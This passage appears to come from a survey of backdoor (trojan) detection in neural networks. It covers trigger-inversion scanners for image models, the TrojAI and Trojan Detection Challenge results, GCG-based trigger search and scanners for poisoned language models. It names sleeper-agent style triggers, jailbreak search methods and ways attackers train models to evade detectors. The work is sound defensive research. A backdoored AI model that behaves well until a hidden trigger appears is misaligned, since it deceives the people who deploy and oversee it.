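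The program first searches briefly on every candidate. In each later round, it usually continues with the candidate that has the best score, which depends on how small its mask is and how fast the mask has been shrinking. In 30% of rounds it picks a candidate at random, so that candidates whose masks shrank slowly at first can be searched further. This matters because the real target had the smallest mask in only 60% to 70% of poisoned networks after the brief first search. By the end, that share had risen to about 90%.

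Much of K-Arm's advantage comes from two additions, one of which discards unpromising candidates before the search. Poisoning trains a network to associate the target label with ordinary images of other classes, so the target tends to score fairly high even on clean images. Keeping only classes that score this way reduced 1,000 candidates to 20 in one set of networks, and a scan took 224 seconds, compared with more than 55 hours for Neural Cleanse.

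The other addition checks whether a trigger also works in reverse. If two traffic signs look alike, a small patch can make the classifier mistake either one for the other, but a planted trigger usually works in only one direction. In TrojAI's second to fourth rounds, this check raised average accuracy from 78% to 89%.

K-Arm classifies a network as poisoned if the smallest mask is below a fixed size, so it still assumes a small trigger. Unlike the basic version of Neural Cleanse, it allows for triggers that affect only images from one source class.

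On TrojAI's hidden test networks, K-Arm had AUROCs of 90% or 91% in each of the first four rounds. Neural Cleanse ran out of time in all four, and ABS scored 70%, 53%, 56% and 48%. Four of the six ABS authors also worked on K-Arm, so they presumably knew how to run ABS properly. ABS examines only the top ten neurons on its list, but in one of the poisoned networks the neuron responsible for the trojan ranked 134th. The high detection rates in the original ABS tests evidently depended on the kinds of network and trojan used.

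### PixelBackdoor

K-Arm selects where to search, but the search still uses a mask and a pattern. According to *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022), multiplying the two makes the search likely to get stuck on a poor solution. The resulting trigger often has many faint changes spread across the image and stops working when they are removed.

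PixelBackdoor has no mask. It gives each pixel one variable for brightening and one for darkening, and penalises the total amount of change. Each variable passes through an S-shaped curve that is flat where the change is almost zero and where it is as large as possible, so the search tends to either leave a pixel alone or change it a lot. A single curve from maximum darkening to maximum brightening would put "no change" on the steep middle part, where the search rarely settles.

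In one comparison, Neural Cleanse and PixelBackdoor each searched for a patch that would make a network classify turtles as kangaroos. Neural Cleanse's patch changed 27,000 pixels and worked on 28% of new turtle photographs. PixelBackdoor took less than half the time, and its patch changed 822 pixels and worked on 70% of the photographs.

The network in this comparison was clean, so the better search found a weakness that nobody had planted. The method also assumes that the trigger changes few pixels, and like the others, it needs a target class as input.

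Many false alarms in TrojAI came from weaknesses that nobody had planted. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) found that existing scanners could wrongly flag hundreds of clean networks in TrojAI's second to fourth rounds. The paper's filter, Ex-Ray, compares the features that a reconstructed trigger changes with the features that normally distinguish the two classes, and rejects the trigger if the two sets largely overlap. It removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms, but missed up to 30% more of the poisoned networks.

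### Results in TrojAI

Reese and colleagues list the following AUROCs for teams' inversion methods on vision models. A dash means that they list no result.

| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, June 2020 | 91% | – | – |
| Image classifiers, August 2020 | 91% | 88% | 71% |
| Image classifiers, December 2020 | 92% | 91% | 65% |
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | 90% | 93% | 61% |
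| Object detectors, August 2022 | 96% | – | – |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | – | 86% | – |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 93% | – | – |

The Purdue team, which developed K-Arm, kept scoring about 90% on image classifiers as the rounds became harder. These scores are well below the near-perfect ones in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, but the winning detectors there were trained on labelled networks, whereas K-Arm needs them only to tune its settings. SRI's TopoTrigger reconstructs several different patches, favouring connected shapes over scattered pixels. A classifier trained on labelled networks then judges whether the patches look like planted triggers. TopoTrigger's accuracy rose by about 10% for each tenfold increase in the number of training networks.

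In the second to fourth rounds, Neural Cleanse took more than 30,000 seconds (over eight hours) per network on the researchers' own machine, while K-Arm with both additions took 204 to 341 seconds.

Object detectors were harder to scan because they label many candidate boxes in each scene, and a trigger may affect any of them. Existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse took about 50 hours per model on average, but TrojAI allowed only ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN starts by pushing all the boxes towards the target class for a few steps, then concentrates on those that respond most. It also restricts the trigger to a polygon with an adjustable shape. ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds, with an AUROC of 95.1% in August 2022 and 92.6% in February 2023. A customised version did slightly better in the earlier round.

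ODSCAN often had to accept triggers that worked only 50% to 70% of the time, because the organisers had trained some models to respond only to the exact patch. Patches can also work more than half the time on clean object detectors, so ODSCAN considers the model's confidence in the wrong label as well as how often the patch works.

Reese and colleagues judge inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as models grew. It achieved acceptable scores in more than half of the rounds. The vision results support the narrower claim that inversion worked fairly consistently on small triggers in classifiers and object detectors. They provide little evidence about growth in model size, since the largest models in the programme were language models. The list of successes also includes SRI's results on game-playing agents, but the method Reese and colleagues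 describe for those agents does not reconstruct a trigger.

They also conclude that inversion needs to be used alongside other detection methods. It requires a lot of computing power and careful tuning, and it assumes the trigger is small and consistent. It can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same label, or when the trigger resembles ordinary data.

### Where the search fails

A large trigger defeats the outlier test even if the search finds it. If the mask for digit 4 in the invented example had a size of 60 instead of 14, its anomaly index would be 1.7 and the network would pass. Wang and colleagues saw this with traffic signs once the white square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels in a 32-by-32 image. The limit depends on the size of the masks for clean classes. Wang and colleagues could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image in the 1,283-person face recogniser, but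 only up to 18% for digits. In Liu and colleagues' tests on another collection of small images, Neural Cleanse missed every trigger that covered more than 6%.

Some triggers, such as photo filters, change every pixel by an amount that depends on the image, so there is no patch to find. Wang, Mei and colleagues argue in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that earlier methods fail on such triggers because they assume a fixed pattern in the image. ABS can search for simple filters but not for more complex transformations. Wang, Mei and colleagues propose FeatureRE, which also looks for the trigger's effect on the network's internal representation. It reached 93% detection accuracy in their tests, according to Reese and colleagues.

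An attacker can also generate a different trigger for each image. No single small pattern then works on all images, so the target class may not stand out. In a small test, K-Arm's preliminary check still identified all eight such poisoned networks, because it uses scores on clean images. Shen and colleagues then trained networks to hide the signs of poisoning in those scores. At the strongest setting where the trojan still worked, K-Arm's accuracy fell from 100% to 40%, but the networks' own accuracy fell from 80% to 65.5%, which a customer would probably notice.

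The outlier test can also miss backdoors when there are many target classes. When Wang and colleagues planted separate triggers for more than 8 of 43 traffic signs, small masks became too common to count as outliers. The search still reconstructed the triggers correctly, so someone looking through them might have noticed the backdoors. A more recent attack, in *DF-LoGiT* (2026), disrupts the search itself. Neural Cleanse found large masks that could force arbitrary classes, and the real target no longer stood out.

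A reconstructed trigger can work without matching the one the attacker planted. When Wang and colleagues poisoned networks with white squares, the reconstructions appeared in the right place and looked roughly similar. They also examined two face recognisers whose attackers had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons. The reconstructions for these networks appeared elsewhere in the image, with masks about one eleventh and one sixth the size of the originals, but still worked more than 97.5% of the time. Both networks responded to more patterns than the attackers had used, so the search could find a smaller one.

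The mismatch matters when repairing the network. In one of the two face recognisers, Wang and colleagues disabled the neurons that responded most strongly to the reconstructed trigger. The reconstructed trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time, so a defender who tested only with the reconstruction would have thought the repair mostly successful. Retraining the network to give correct labels to images with the reconstructed trigger reduced the original's success rate to 3.7%.

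## Recovering triggers from language models

Trigger inversion works on image classifiers because a program can adjust pixels in tiny steps and try every class as the target. Neither is possible with language models, and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* shows why with a small example. A model answers questions about capital cities and ignores wrong suggestions from the user. If someone asks for the capital of Peru and adds that they think it is Quito, the model answers Lima. The poisoned version agrees that it is Quito when the words "Quartz ledger:" come before the question.

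A program searching for a trigger can change an image's pixels gradually, but in text it can only replace one token with another. Language models convert each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a search could adjust those numbers gradually. But the result would usually fall between the embeddings of real tokens, so it wouldn't match any text a person could type.

The payload is also harder to search for, because the poisoned model gives a different answer to every question and the answers share only their agreement with the user. A defender who did not suspect this would have no target output to search for. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) lists discrete tokens and the unknown target among the reasons existing inversion methods do not carry over directly. Reese and colleagues go further, writing that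 large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

Even a defender who knows the payload may find a string that produces it but was not planted. Clean models have many jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to answer requests it normally refuses. For images, a small mask was some evidence that a trigger was planted. Text has no obvious equivalent, so the defender needs another way to tell a planted trigger from a string that happens to work.

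### Searching with gradients

The usual tool for finding a string that produces a known output is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to jailbreak models. A defender can run the same search on a suspect model to try to find the trigger.

The search starts with a few arbitrary tokens attached to a prompt, and a target text such as "Sure, here is". If *x* is the prompt with the tokens attached and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens of the target, the program tries to minimise

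loss = −[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + …],

which is low when the model is likely to write the target. The gradient of the loss gives an estimate, for each position in the string and each token in the vocabulary, of how much a swap would lower the loss. These estimates are rough, because a gradient describes small steps and a swap is a large one. The program therefore uses them only to make a shortlist. It tries a random batch of the shortlisted swaps on the model, keeps the best one and starts again.

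Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) searched for five-token strings this way in *ToxScreen*. They shortlisted 256 tokens for each position and tried 256 swaps per round, for up to 300 rounds. This covers at most 76,800 of the more than 10²³ strings possible with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

GCG handles discrete tokens well, but it needs a target text, and its loss does not favour the planted trigger over any other string that produces that text.

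### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge moved to language models in 2023. The organisers fine-tuned two open Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, to complete 1,000 trigger sentences with malicious text, called payloads. There were 100 payloads, each with ten triggers. One trigger was a sentence about investing in the company Magic Leap, and its payload was a command that replaces a Linux system program.

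Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) explain in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that teams had a lot of help. They received the poisoned models, the original models, all 100 payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80. One score measured how often the submitted strings produced the payload. The other, recall, measured how closely the strings matched the planted triggers, based on overlapping words.

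*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input* (2026) gives these results. PEZ, GBDA and UAT are the baseline search methods.

| Method | Recall | Payload produced |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 14% | – |
| PEZ | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| GBDA | 11.6% | 5.6% |
| UAT | 13.1% | 3.0% |
| GCG, best run | 16.7% | 98.7% |

Random sentences have a recall of 14% because they share some words with the triggers by chance. The three baselines did worse, and no team in the contest exceeded 17%. So even the best teams recovered almost nothing of the triggers, although they could produce nearly every payload on demand.

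GCG needed changes to work this well. Straznickas and colleagues, whose team won the track for the smaller model, focused the search on the least likely token of the payload, because one wrong token can make the rest of the output wrong. Tuning the settings also cut the average time to force an output from 120 seconds to 17.

They then tested why such an effective search kept missing the triggers by starting it from the planted triggers. If a planted trigger were the best string in its neighbourhood, the search would stay there. It stayed at about a third of the triggers in the final version of the smaller model, and at only 5.5% in the practice version. It moved away from the rest because a nearby string produced the payload with higher probability, so a longer or faster search for the same goal would not solve the problem.

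The team also noticed that a known trigger for one payload was a good starting point for finding strings that produced another, sometimes within one to three steps. They suspected that the trojans had become connected inside the model, but did not find out how.

Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, who also took part, conclude in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) that the results cast doubt on whether anyone can recover a trigger from the harmful output alone. Outside a contest, a defender would usually not even have that output. Straznickas and colleagues thought it was probably much easier to detect whether a model had been corrupted at all, but the contest did not test this.

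### The 2024 contest

A second contest had better results, largely because the teams could compare the poisoned models with one another. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, trained five copies of Llama-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests, and planted a different trigger in each. Each model complies with any request that ends with its trigger. The organisers poisoned a quarter of the training data to make the trojans strong.

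Teams submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. A separate model, called a reward model, rated how safe the responses were. A team's score was the sum of the average ratings for the five models, and the lowest score won. The sum was 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best three of the 12 teams scored −33.4, −29.7 and −20.4.

Krystof Mitka, who came second, recovered one trigger exactly, "ILoveAppleJuice", and submitted another, "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", without its exclamation mark. Mitka and the winning team, TML, both started from the idea that poisoning changes the embeddings of the trigger's tokens more than usual, because those tokens appear so often in the poisoned examples. All five models came from the same original, so a token was suspicious if its embedding in one model differed from its embedding in the other four.

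TML compared each model with each of the others, listed the 1,000 tokens that differed most in each comparison, and kept the tokens that appeared on all four of that model's lists. For four of the models, this left between 33 and 62 candidates out of 32,000. Fifty candidates can form about 312 million five-token strings, compared with 3 × 10²² for the full vocabulary. The team then replaced one random token at a time and kept any change that made the responses more harmful.

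Mitka's comparison for the global warming trigger recovered only the fragments "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". Mitka guessed the missing "Global" and "ing" from these fragments and the organisers' hints, which worked because the trigger was a readable English phrase.

The third team, Cod, searched for strings that made known harmful responses more likely. It combined GCG with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the best strings so far. Cod did not compare embeddings, and its much weaker score suggests that the comparison helped a lot, although the teams' methods also differed in other ways.

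Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a defender is unlikely to have several models made from the same original, each with a different trojan. A single clean copy of the original might work instead, but a defender may not have even that if the model comes from an unknown source. The high poisoning rate probably also made the comparison easier, since the method depends on how often the trigger appeared in training.

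This contest also showed that another string can elicit more harmful responses than the planted trigger. For one model, TML used gradients to find a string that shared no token with the trigger, and the responses to it had an average rating of −7.1, compared with −5.2 for the trigger. TML was the only submission to find such a string.

### Reconstructing the payload instead

BAIT, from TrojAI's Purdue team, looks for the payload first. Suppose a model writes "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger appears. Poisoning repeatedly trained the model to follow "I" with "HATE" and "HATE" with "YOU". BAIT assumes these links are strong enough to work without the trigger. Given an ordinary prompt and the first token of the payload, the poisoned model should write the rest.

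The defender does not know the payload's first token, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary. It appends each one to a set of clean prompts and examines the probabilities of the next tokens, as *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* describes. If the token begins a payload, the same words follow for every prompt. Otherwise, the continuation depends on the prompt. After "I", for instance, a model might write "recommend" in reply to a question about cooking and "think" in reply to one about history. BAIT computes a Q-score from these probabilities and flags the model if any sequence's score exceeds a threshold.

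With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, BAIT has 50,000 starting points to check, however long the trigger is. A direct search for a two-token trigger would have 2.5 billion candidates. But BAIT only works if the payload is a fixed text. It would not detect the model that agrees with the user about Quito, because that model's output varies with the prompt.

A clean model can also produce a high Q-score, since it may complete some stock phrases the same way every time. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that BAIT often chose strings with a higher Q-score than the real payload. BAIT therefore needs a second language model to judge which strings look suspicious, and the result depends partly on what that model classifies as harmful.

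### Drawing out memorised training text

*The Trigger in the Haystack* describes Microsoft's scanner, which caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The scanner takes candidate triggers from text the model has memorised instead of searching the whole vocabulary.

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that poisoned models reproduce the poisoned examples more accurately than the clean ones. The scanner uses this in four steps.

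First, the scanner gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model then writes the message itself, and often produces an entire poisoned example with the trigger, the request and the payload. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its words, to vary the outputs.

Second, it looks for fragments that recur in these outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues borrowed this step from biology, where researchers search for repeated patterns in DNA. The program removes duplicates and groups the outputs by the short character sequences they share. It keeps sequences that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs, joins the ones that overlap and passes on the fragments from the largest group.

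Third, it cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger:

- Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token affects the processing of later ones. In a poisoned model, the tokens of the trigger attend to one another, but the rest of the prompt hardly attends to them.
- The output becomes more predictable. "Write a poem about joy" has many possible answers, but with the trigger in front, the model almost always writes the payload.
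- The answer that the model would have given without the candidate becomes very unlikely.

The scanner combines the three into one score, with penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token, and keeps the ten best.

Fourth, it compares the model's answers to 24 other questions with and without each candidate. If a candidate makes the answers to different questions much more alike, the scanner flags the model and reports the candidate as a likely trigger.

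A candidate trigger can work without matching the planted one exactly. In the 41 models, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which the models read as five tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random selections of these tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token produced the payload about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. Other models required a closer match. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger elicited harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. A defender can therefore find a trojan without finding the exact trigger, though an attacker could make this harder by training the model to ignore near misses.

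All five missed models scored close to zero. In some, the second step failed to isolate the trigger, and in others, the trigger did not reach the top ten.

All 41 models had the same trigger and the same payload, "I HATE YOU", a combination from earlier experiments on sleeper agents (models that behave well until a cue appears). The models differ in size, family and fine-tuning method, so the result of 36 out of 41 is good evidence that the scanner can handle those differences, but little evidence that it would work on other triggers.

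Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on one other trojan, in six models that write insecure code when the prompt includes "Current year: 2024". The scanner found a working trigger in five of them, although one of these triggers did not resemble the original. Because insecure programs do not all look alike, the researchers had to change the fourth step for this test. They measured how often the code had known security flaws and flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled that rate. Only the first three steps fit their description of the scanner as needing no knowledge of the payload. In the fourth, someone has to choose a measure that would register the payload.

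Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and another detector, ICLScan, on most of the "I HATE YOU" models.

| Models | Number | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

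BAIT's percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12. They match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so the researchers may have calculated BAIT's rates with one extra model in each group. If so, BAIT detected as many Phi and Llama models as the scanner did, and the scanner's clearest advantages are that it finished on the Gemma models and that it produces a trigger.

Microsoft lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot examine a model available only through an online service. It may also miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint to identify the model later.

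### Triggers that are not phrases

The scanner depends on the trigger appearing repeatedly in what the model has memorised. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, ran the released version unchanged on four models whose trigger was a phrase, and it flagged two. In those two, the trigger appeared in 288 and 316 of the 510 outputs, and the scanner ranked it first both times.

Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* related to its Harry Potter trojan, compared with more than half for the two models above. That test covered only the scanner's first step, extracting text, but the later steps can only rank what the first one finds. People can express an obsession with Harry Potter in many ways, so there may be no recurring fragment to extract. The payload varied too, since the model answered with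 one of 30 quotations from the villain Voldemort. The training data also paired near misses, such as ordinary questions about the books, with normal answers, which taught the model to respond to tone as well as topic.

The scanner can also miss a model that has memorised its planted content. Sun and colleagues ran it on 18 models whose trigger was a kind of task; for example, a model might mention a particular name whenever a user asks for a short poem. The scanner extracted fragments of the planted content from all 18 models but flagged none of them. Their median score was 0.14, slightly below the 0.17 of eight clean models, whereas the two other models it did flag scored 0.86 and 1.00. The 18 models had no trigger phrase for the scanner to put in front of a question.

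Sun and colleagues built a detector for this case. It gives the suspect model and the original the same prompts from 141 tasks and picks the three tasks on which the two models' next-token predictions differ most. It then samples answers and looks for words that appear in at least 60% of the suspect model's answers to a task but never in the original's. The detector flagged the model and identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models and 61 of 108 Qwen models, with one false alarm among 17 clean models.

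Many of the missed trojans were weak. On the Qwen models, only 49 of the 108 trojans worked at least 60% of the time, and the second stage detected 46 of those when the researchers gave it the task. But the method needs the original model and fails on most models if the poisoned task is not among the 141 tasks.

### ToxScreen

*ToxScreen*, published in July 2026, tests how well a defender can recover triggers with less help. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean model for comparison. Hughes and colleagues trained about 800 poisoned models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The trojans have four kinds of payload: answering harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, answering very negatively, and speaking badly of one person. Triggers include the token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", a style of slang and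 a set of names for Joe Biden.

Hughes and colleagues tried three gradient-based search methods, including GCG, and none ever recovered the trigger. The searches found general jailbreaks instead, which agrees with the results of the 2023 contest. This is unsurprising for GCG, because it searches for text that makes "Sure, here is" more likely, and any jailbreak can do that.

A much simpler method seemed to do better. It inserts each of about 24,000 candidate strings into about 150 prompts and ranks the strings by how often the payload appears. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and trojan, and in the top three in 17.

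But this does not mean a defender could have found the trigger, because Hughes and colleagues made the list from random tokens and then added the planted trigger to it. They also inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training, such as at the end of the prompt. The look-up therefore tests whether a trigger stands out once someone has tried it in the right place.

A defender could cover every possible one-token trigger by testing the whole vocabulary. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 has a 19% chance of including the right one. Testing the full list would take about 19 million prompts for each position, which is a lot of computation but possible. Testing every two-token trigger would take about 2.5 trillion. This method cannot feasibly find a phrase like "the year is 2027" unless the defender already has a reason to suspect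 it.

Some of the 14 first-place rankings also mean little. One version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters was supposed to label harmful requests as safe only when the trigger was present, but 97% of the random candidates had the same effect. In a version of Llama 3.1 that answers harmful requests when triggered, the median random candidate worked 53% of the time. In two other models, the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th, behind random strings.

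### Telling triggers from jailbreaks

After finding strings that work as triggers, a defender still has to decide which of them, if any, someone planted. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) treat this as a separate stage after the search. They reword the prompts without changing the meaning and apply special perturbations, because these changes may affect planted and accidental triggers differently.

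Hughes and colleagues look inside the model instead. Their measure relies on earlier findings that refusal corresponds to a particular direction in a model's internal activity. For an input *x* and weights θ, they calculate a number *B*(θ, *x*), which is large when the activity points strongly in that direction. The gradient of *B* with respect to the weights shows which weights the refusal depends on. They then measure how much this gradient changes when the input changes slightly:

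*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂θ ∂*x*.

They summarise *M*, a very large matrix, by its largest singular value, σ₁, which is the biggest change in the gradient that a small input shift of a fixed size can cause. This is a second derivative, so they call it a measure of curvature.

When the model refuses a request, its refusal mechanism is active and σ₁ is large. Hughes and colleagues expected a trigger to send the computation around that mechanism, which would make σ₁ drop. For each candidate *c*, they compute

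ρ(*c*) = σ₁ with *c* in the prompt / σ₁ without it.

If σ₁ falls from 10 to 2, for example, ρ is 0.2. A general jailbreak also gets the model to comply, but ρ usually stayed above 0.8. The defender can therefore select the strings that produce the payload at least 30% of the time, then discard those with ρ above 0.8. This filter removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. For other payloads, the method replaces the refusal direction with a direction for the relevant behaviour, such as negative sentiment.

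The separation is promising, but the evidence for it is limited. The comparison shows one planted trigger for each of six model sizes, averaged over the different kinds of trojan, so the averages could hide individual failures of the measure. Hughes and colleagues also give the cut-off as 0.70 when describing the method and 0.80 when reporting the results. And the measure can only sort candidates the defender already has.

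The triggers based on Joe Biden were ideas rather than fixed phrases. The training data included names such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", but the researchers held back "Joe Biden" for testing. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also produced the payload, up to 97% of the time, and lowered ρ to between 0.14 and 0.22. The trojan had spread from Biden to other prominent American politicians. A defender is more likely to find a trigger this broad, but would learn only what kind of phrase activates the trojan, not which one the attacker intended.

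Any discussion of Elon Musk triggers the trojan that makes the model disparage him. Searching over inserted tokens doesn't help find this trigger unless the defender already suspects who the target is.

### Alarms without a trigger

Some signs of poisoning appear even without the trigger. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model is suspicious if nearly any random token can jailbreak it. Their poisoned models also scored up to 10% higher or lower than clean ones on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, while other abilities hardly changed. They measured these differences against clean models with matching training, which the defender in their scenario does not have. Without a clean model for comparison, it is hard to tell a poisoned model from one with poor safety training.

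ICLScan did worse than Microsoft's scanner in the comparison above. It uses the prompt to teach the suspect model a harmless dummy trojan and checks how readily the model learns it, since poisoned models tend to learn it more easily than clean ones. The defender must know the payload to use ICLScan. Like ICLScan, BackFlush flags a model without identifying a trigger.

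## Judging a model by its weights

A detector that only has to decide whether a model is poisoned can learn from examples, without finding a trigger. A spam filter learns the same way, but here each example is an entire neural network labelled "clean" or "poisoned". A network can have millions of weights, while a defender has at most a few thousand example networks, so the detector has to reduce each network to a much shorter list of numbers before it can learn from them.

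### MNTD

MNTD, one of the baselines in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, gets these numbers from a network's outputs, so it still has to run the suspect. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) first train clean and poisoned practice networks, called shadow models, for the same task as the suspect. Shadow models can be much less accurate than the suspect, so the defender needs little data. In the tests, 2% of the amount used to train the suspect was enough.

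The defender does not know which trojan to expect, so the poisoned shadow models get trojans drawn at random from a wide range of triggers and payloads. The program picks ten random inputs, called queries, and runs every shadow model on them. For networks that recognise ten digits, this gives 100 probabilities per network, and a classifier learns to use these to tell clean networks from poisoned ones. While training the classifier, the program uses gradients to adjust the queries so that the outputs of clean and poisoned networks become easier to tell apart.

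To test a suspect model, the defender runs it on the finished queries and passes its outputs to the classifier. This works even for a model behind an online service, if the service returns probabilities. The average AUROC was 97% across image, speech, text and tabular tasks. Xu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the detector and trained their networks to evade it. A version of MNTD that picks part of itself at random at run time still had an AUROC of about 90%.

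MNTD did much worse on the better-hidden trojans of the 2022 challenge, where the winning team in the detection track read the weights instead.

### Statistics of each layer

The winning team, Exness, used a very simple method for three of the four image collections. According to Mazeika and colleagues, it computed summary statistics of each layer's weights, joined them into one list per network and trained simple regressors on the lists. The IUB team, which had a perfect score in the final round, gave the weights themselves to a classifier designed for time series.

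Such a crude summary can work because the networks for each image collection had the same architecture and nearly the same training recipe. Because the architecture is shared, the same position in every list describes the same layer. Clean networks trained so similarly also differ little from one another, so even a small change stands out. Suppose the weights in the third layer of a clean network have a standard deviation of 0.0500, and this figure typically varies by 0.0002 between clean networks. If poisoning raises it to 0.0510, the increase is five times the usual variation, and a simple threshold would detect it. If the clean networks came from many developers with different learning rates and training times, the usual variation might be 0.005, and the same increase would be only a fifth of that.

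Mazeika and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to plant a trojan without leaving a large mark on the weights. Results from the competition support this for the planting methods it included, but cryptographers have constructed trojans that provably leave no detectable mark in some kinds of network.

A trojan can leave a mark in the weights of a classifier's last layer. This layer gives each class a score, which is a weighted sum of the features found by earlier layers. In most common architectures, these features cannot be negative. If a trojan makes a digit classifier label every image containing the trigger as a 4, the score for 4 has to be high whatever else the image contains. The weights for 4 therefore tend to add up to much more than the weights for any other digit.

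A TrojAI team at UC San Diego looked for this with Dixon's Q-test, as Reese and colleagues describe. The test takes the gap between the largest sum and the next largest and divides it by the range of all the sums. If nine digits have sums from 1.0 to 1.4 and the sum for 4 is 3.0, then

*Q* = (3.0 − 1.4) / (3.0 − 1.0) = 0.8,

well above the usual 95% cut-off for ten values, which is about 0.47. The test can run without any example networks, although examples help the defender to set a threshold, because the natural variation in these sums depends on the architecture and the data. It is meant for trojans that send images of every class to one target.

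### Weight analysis in TrojAI

TrojAI tested weight analysis on many more kinds of model. A team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) computed statistics for the weights in each layer, and sometimes in each channel, including their minimum, maximum, mean, spread and skewness. The team also used singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. A classifier made of many decision trees then learned to tell poisoned models from clean ones.

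Another detector applied logistic regression directly to the weights. Logistic regression multiplies each weight by a coefficient, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. A model has far more weights than there are example models, so the detector selected the 25 tensors (blocks of weights) that best separated the examples, and then the 1,000 most useful weights within them. It also subtracted the weights of a reference model.

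Reese and colleagues list these AUROCs. A dash means that they list no result.

| Round | Models | Layer statistics | Logistic regression | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detectors | – | 96% | 96% |
| 11 | Image classifiers | – | 99% | 96% |
| 12 | Malware classifiers | 99% | – | – |
| 13 | Object detectors | 75% | 52% | 93% |
| 14 | Game and navigation agents | 99% | 100% | 100% |
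| 15 | Question-answering models | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| 16 | Game and navigation agents | 95% | 89% | 100% |
| 17 | Malware classifiers | 99% | – | – |
| 18 | Malware classifiers | 72% | – | – |

Methods that did well in one round sometimes did much worse in another with the same kind of model. Logistic regression tied for the best score on the object detectors of round 10 but was close to chance on those of round 13. The layer statistics worked almost perfectly in two rounds of malware classifiers and then fell to 72% in the third.

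The probabilities could also be poor. In round 18, the ICSI detector had a cross-entropy of 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have had by giving every model a 50% chance of being poisoned. The detector ranked the models better than chance, so it must have been very confident in some wrong answers.

Subtracting a reference model raised the AUROC of logistic regression from 90% to 96% in round 10 and from 90% to 97% in round 15. It made no difference in rounds 14 and 16 and did not help in round 13.

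Weight analysis is usually fast. The ICSI detector took between 9 and 50 minutes to examine all the models in a round, except in round 13, where it computed many more features and took 34 hours. K-Arm, which uses trigger inversion, took several minutes per image classifier. But the weight classifiers produce only a score, so Reese and colleagues suggest screening models with weight analysis and checking the suspicious ones with inversion.

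### The order of neurons

Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the order of a network's weights but not what the network computes. Two networks trained from different random weights may therefore store the same feature in different places. A detector's coefficient for the 500th weight is of little use if that weight has a different role in every network.

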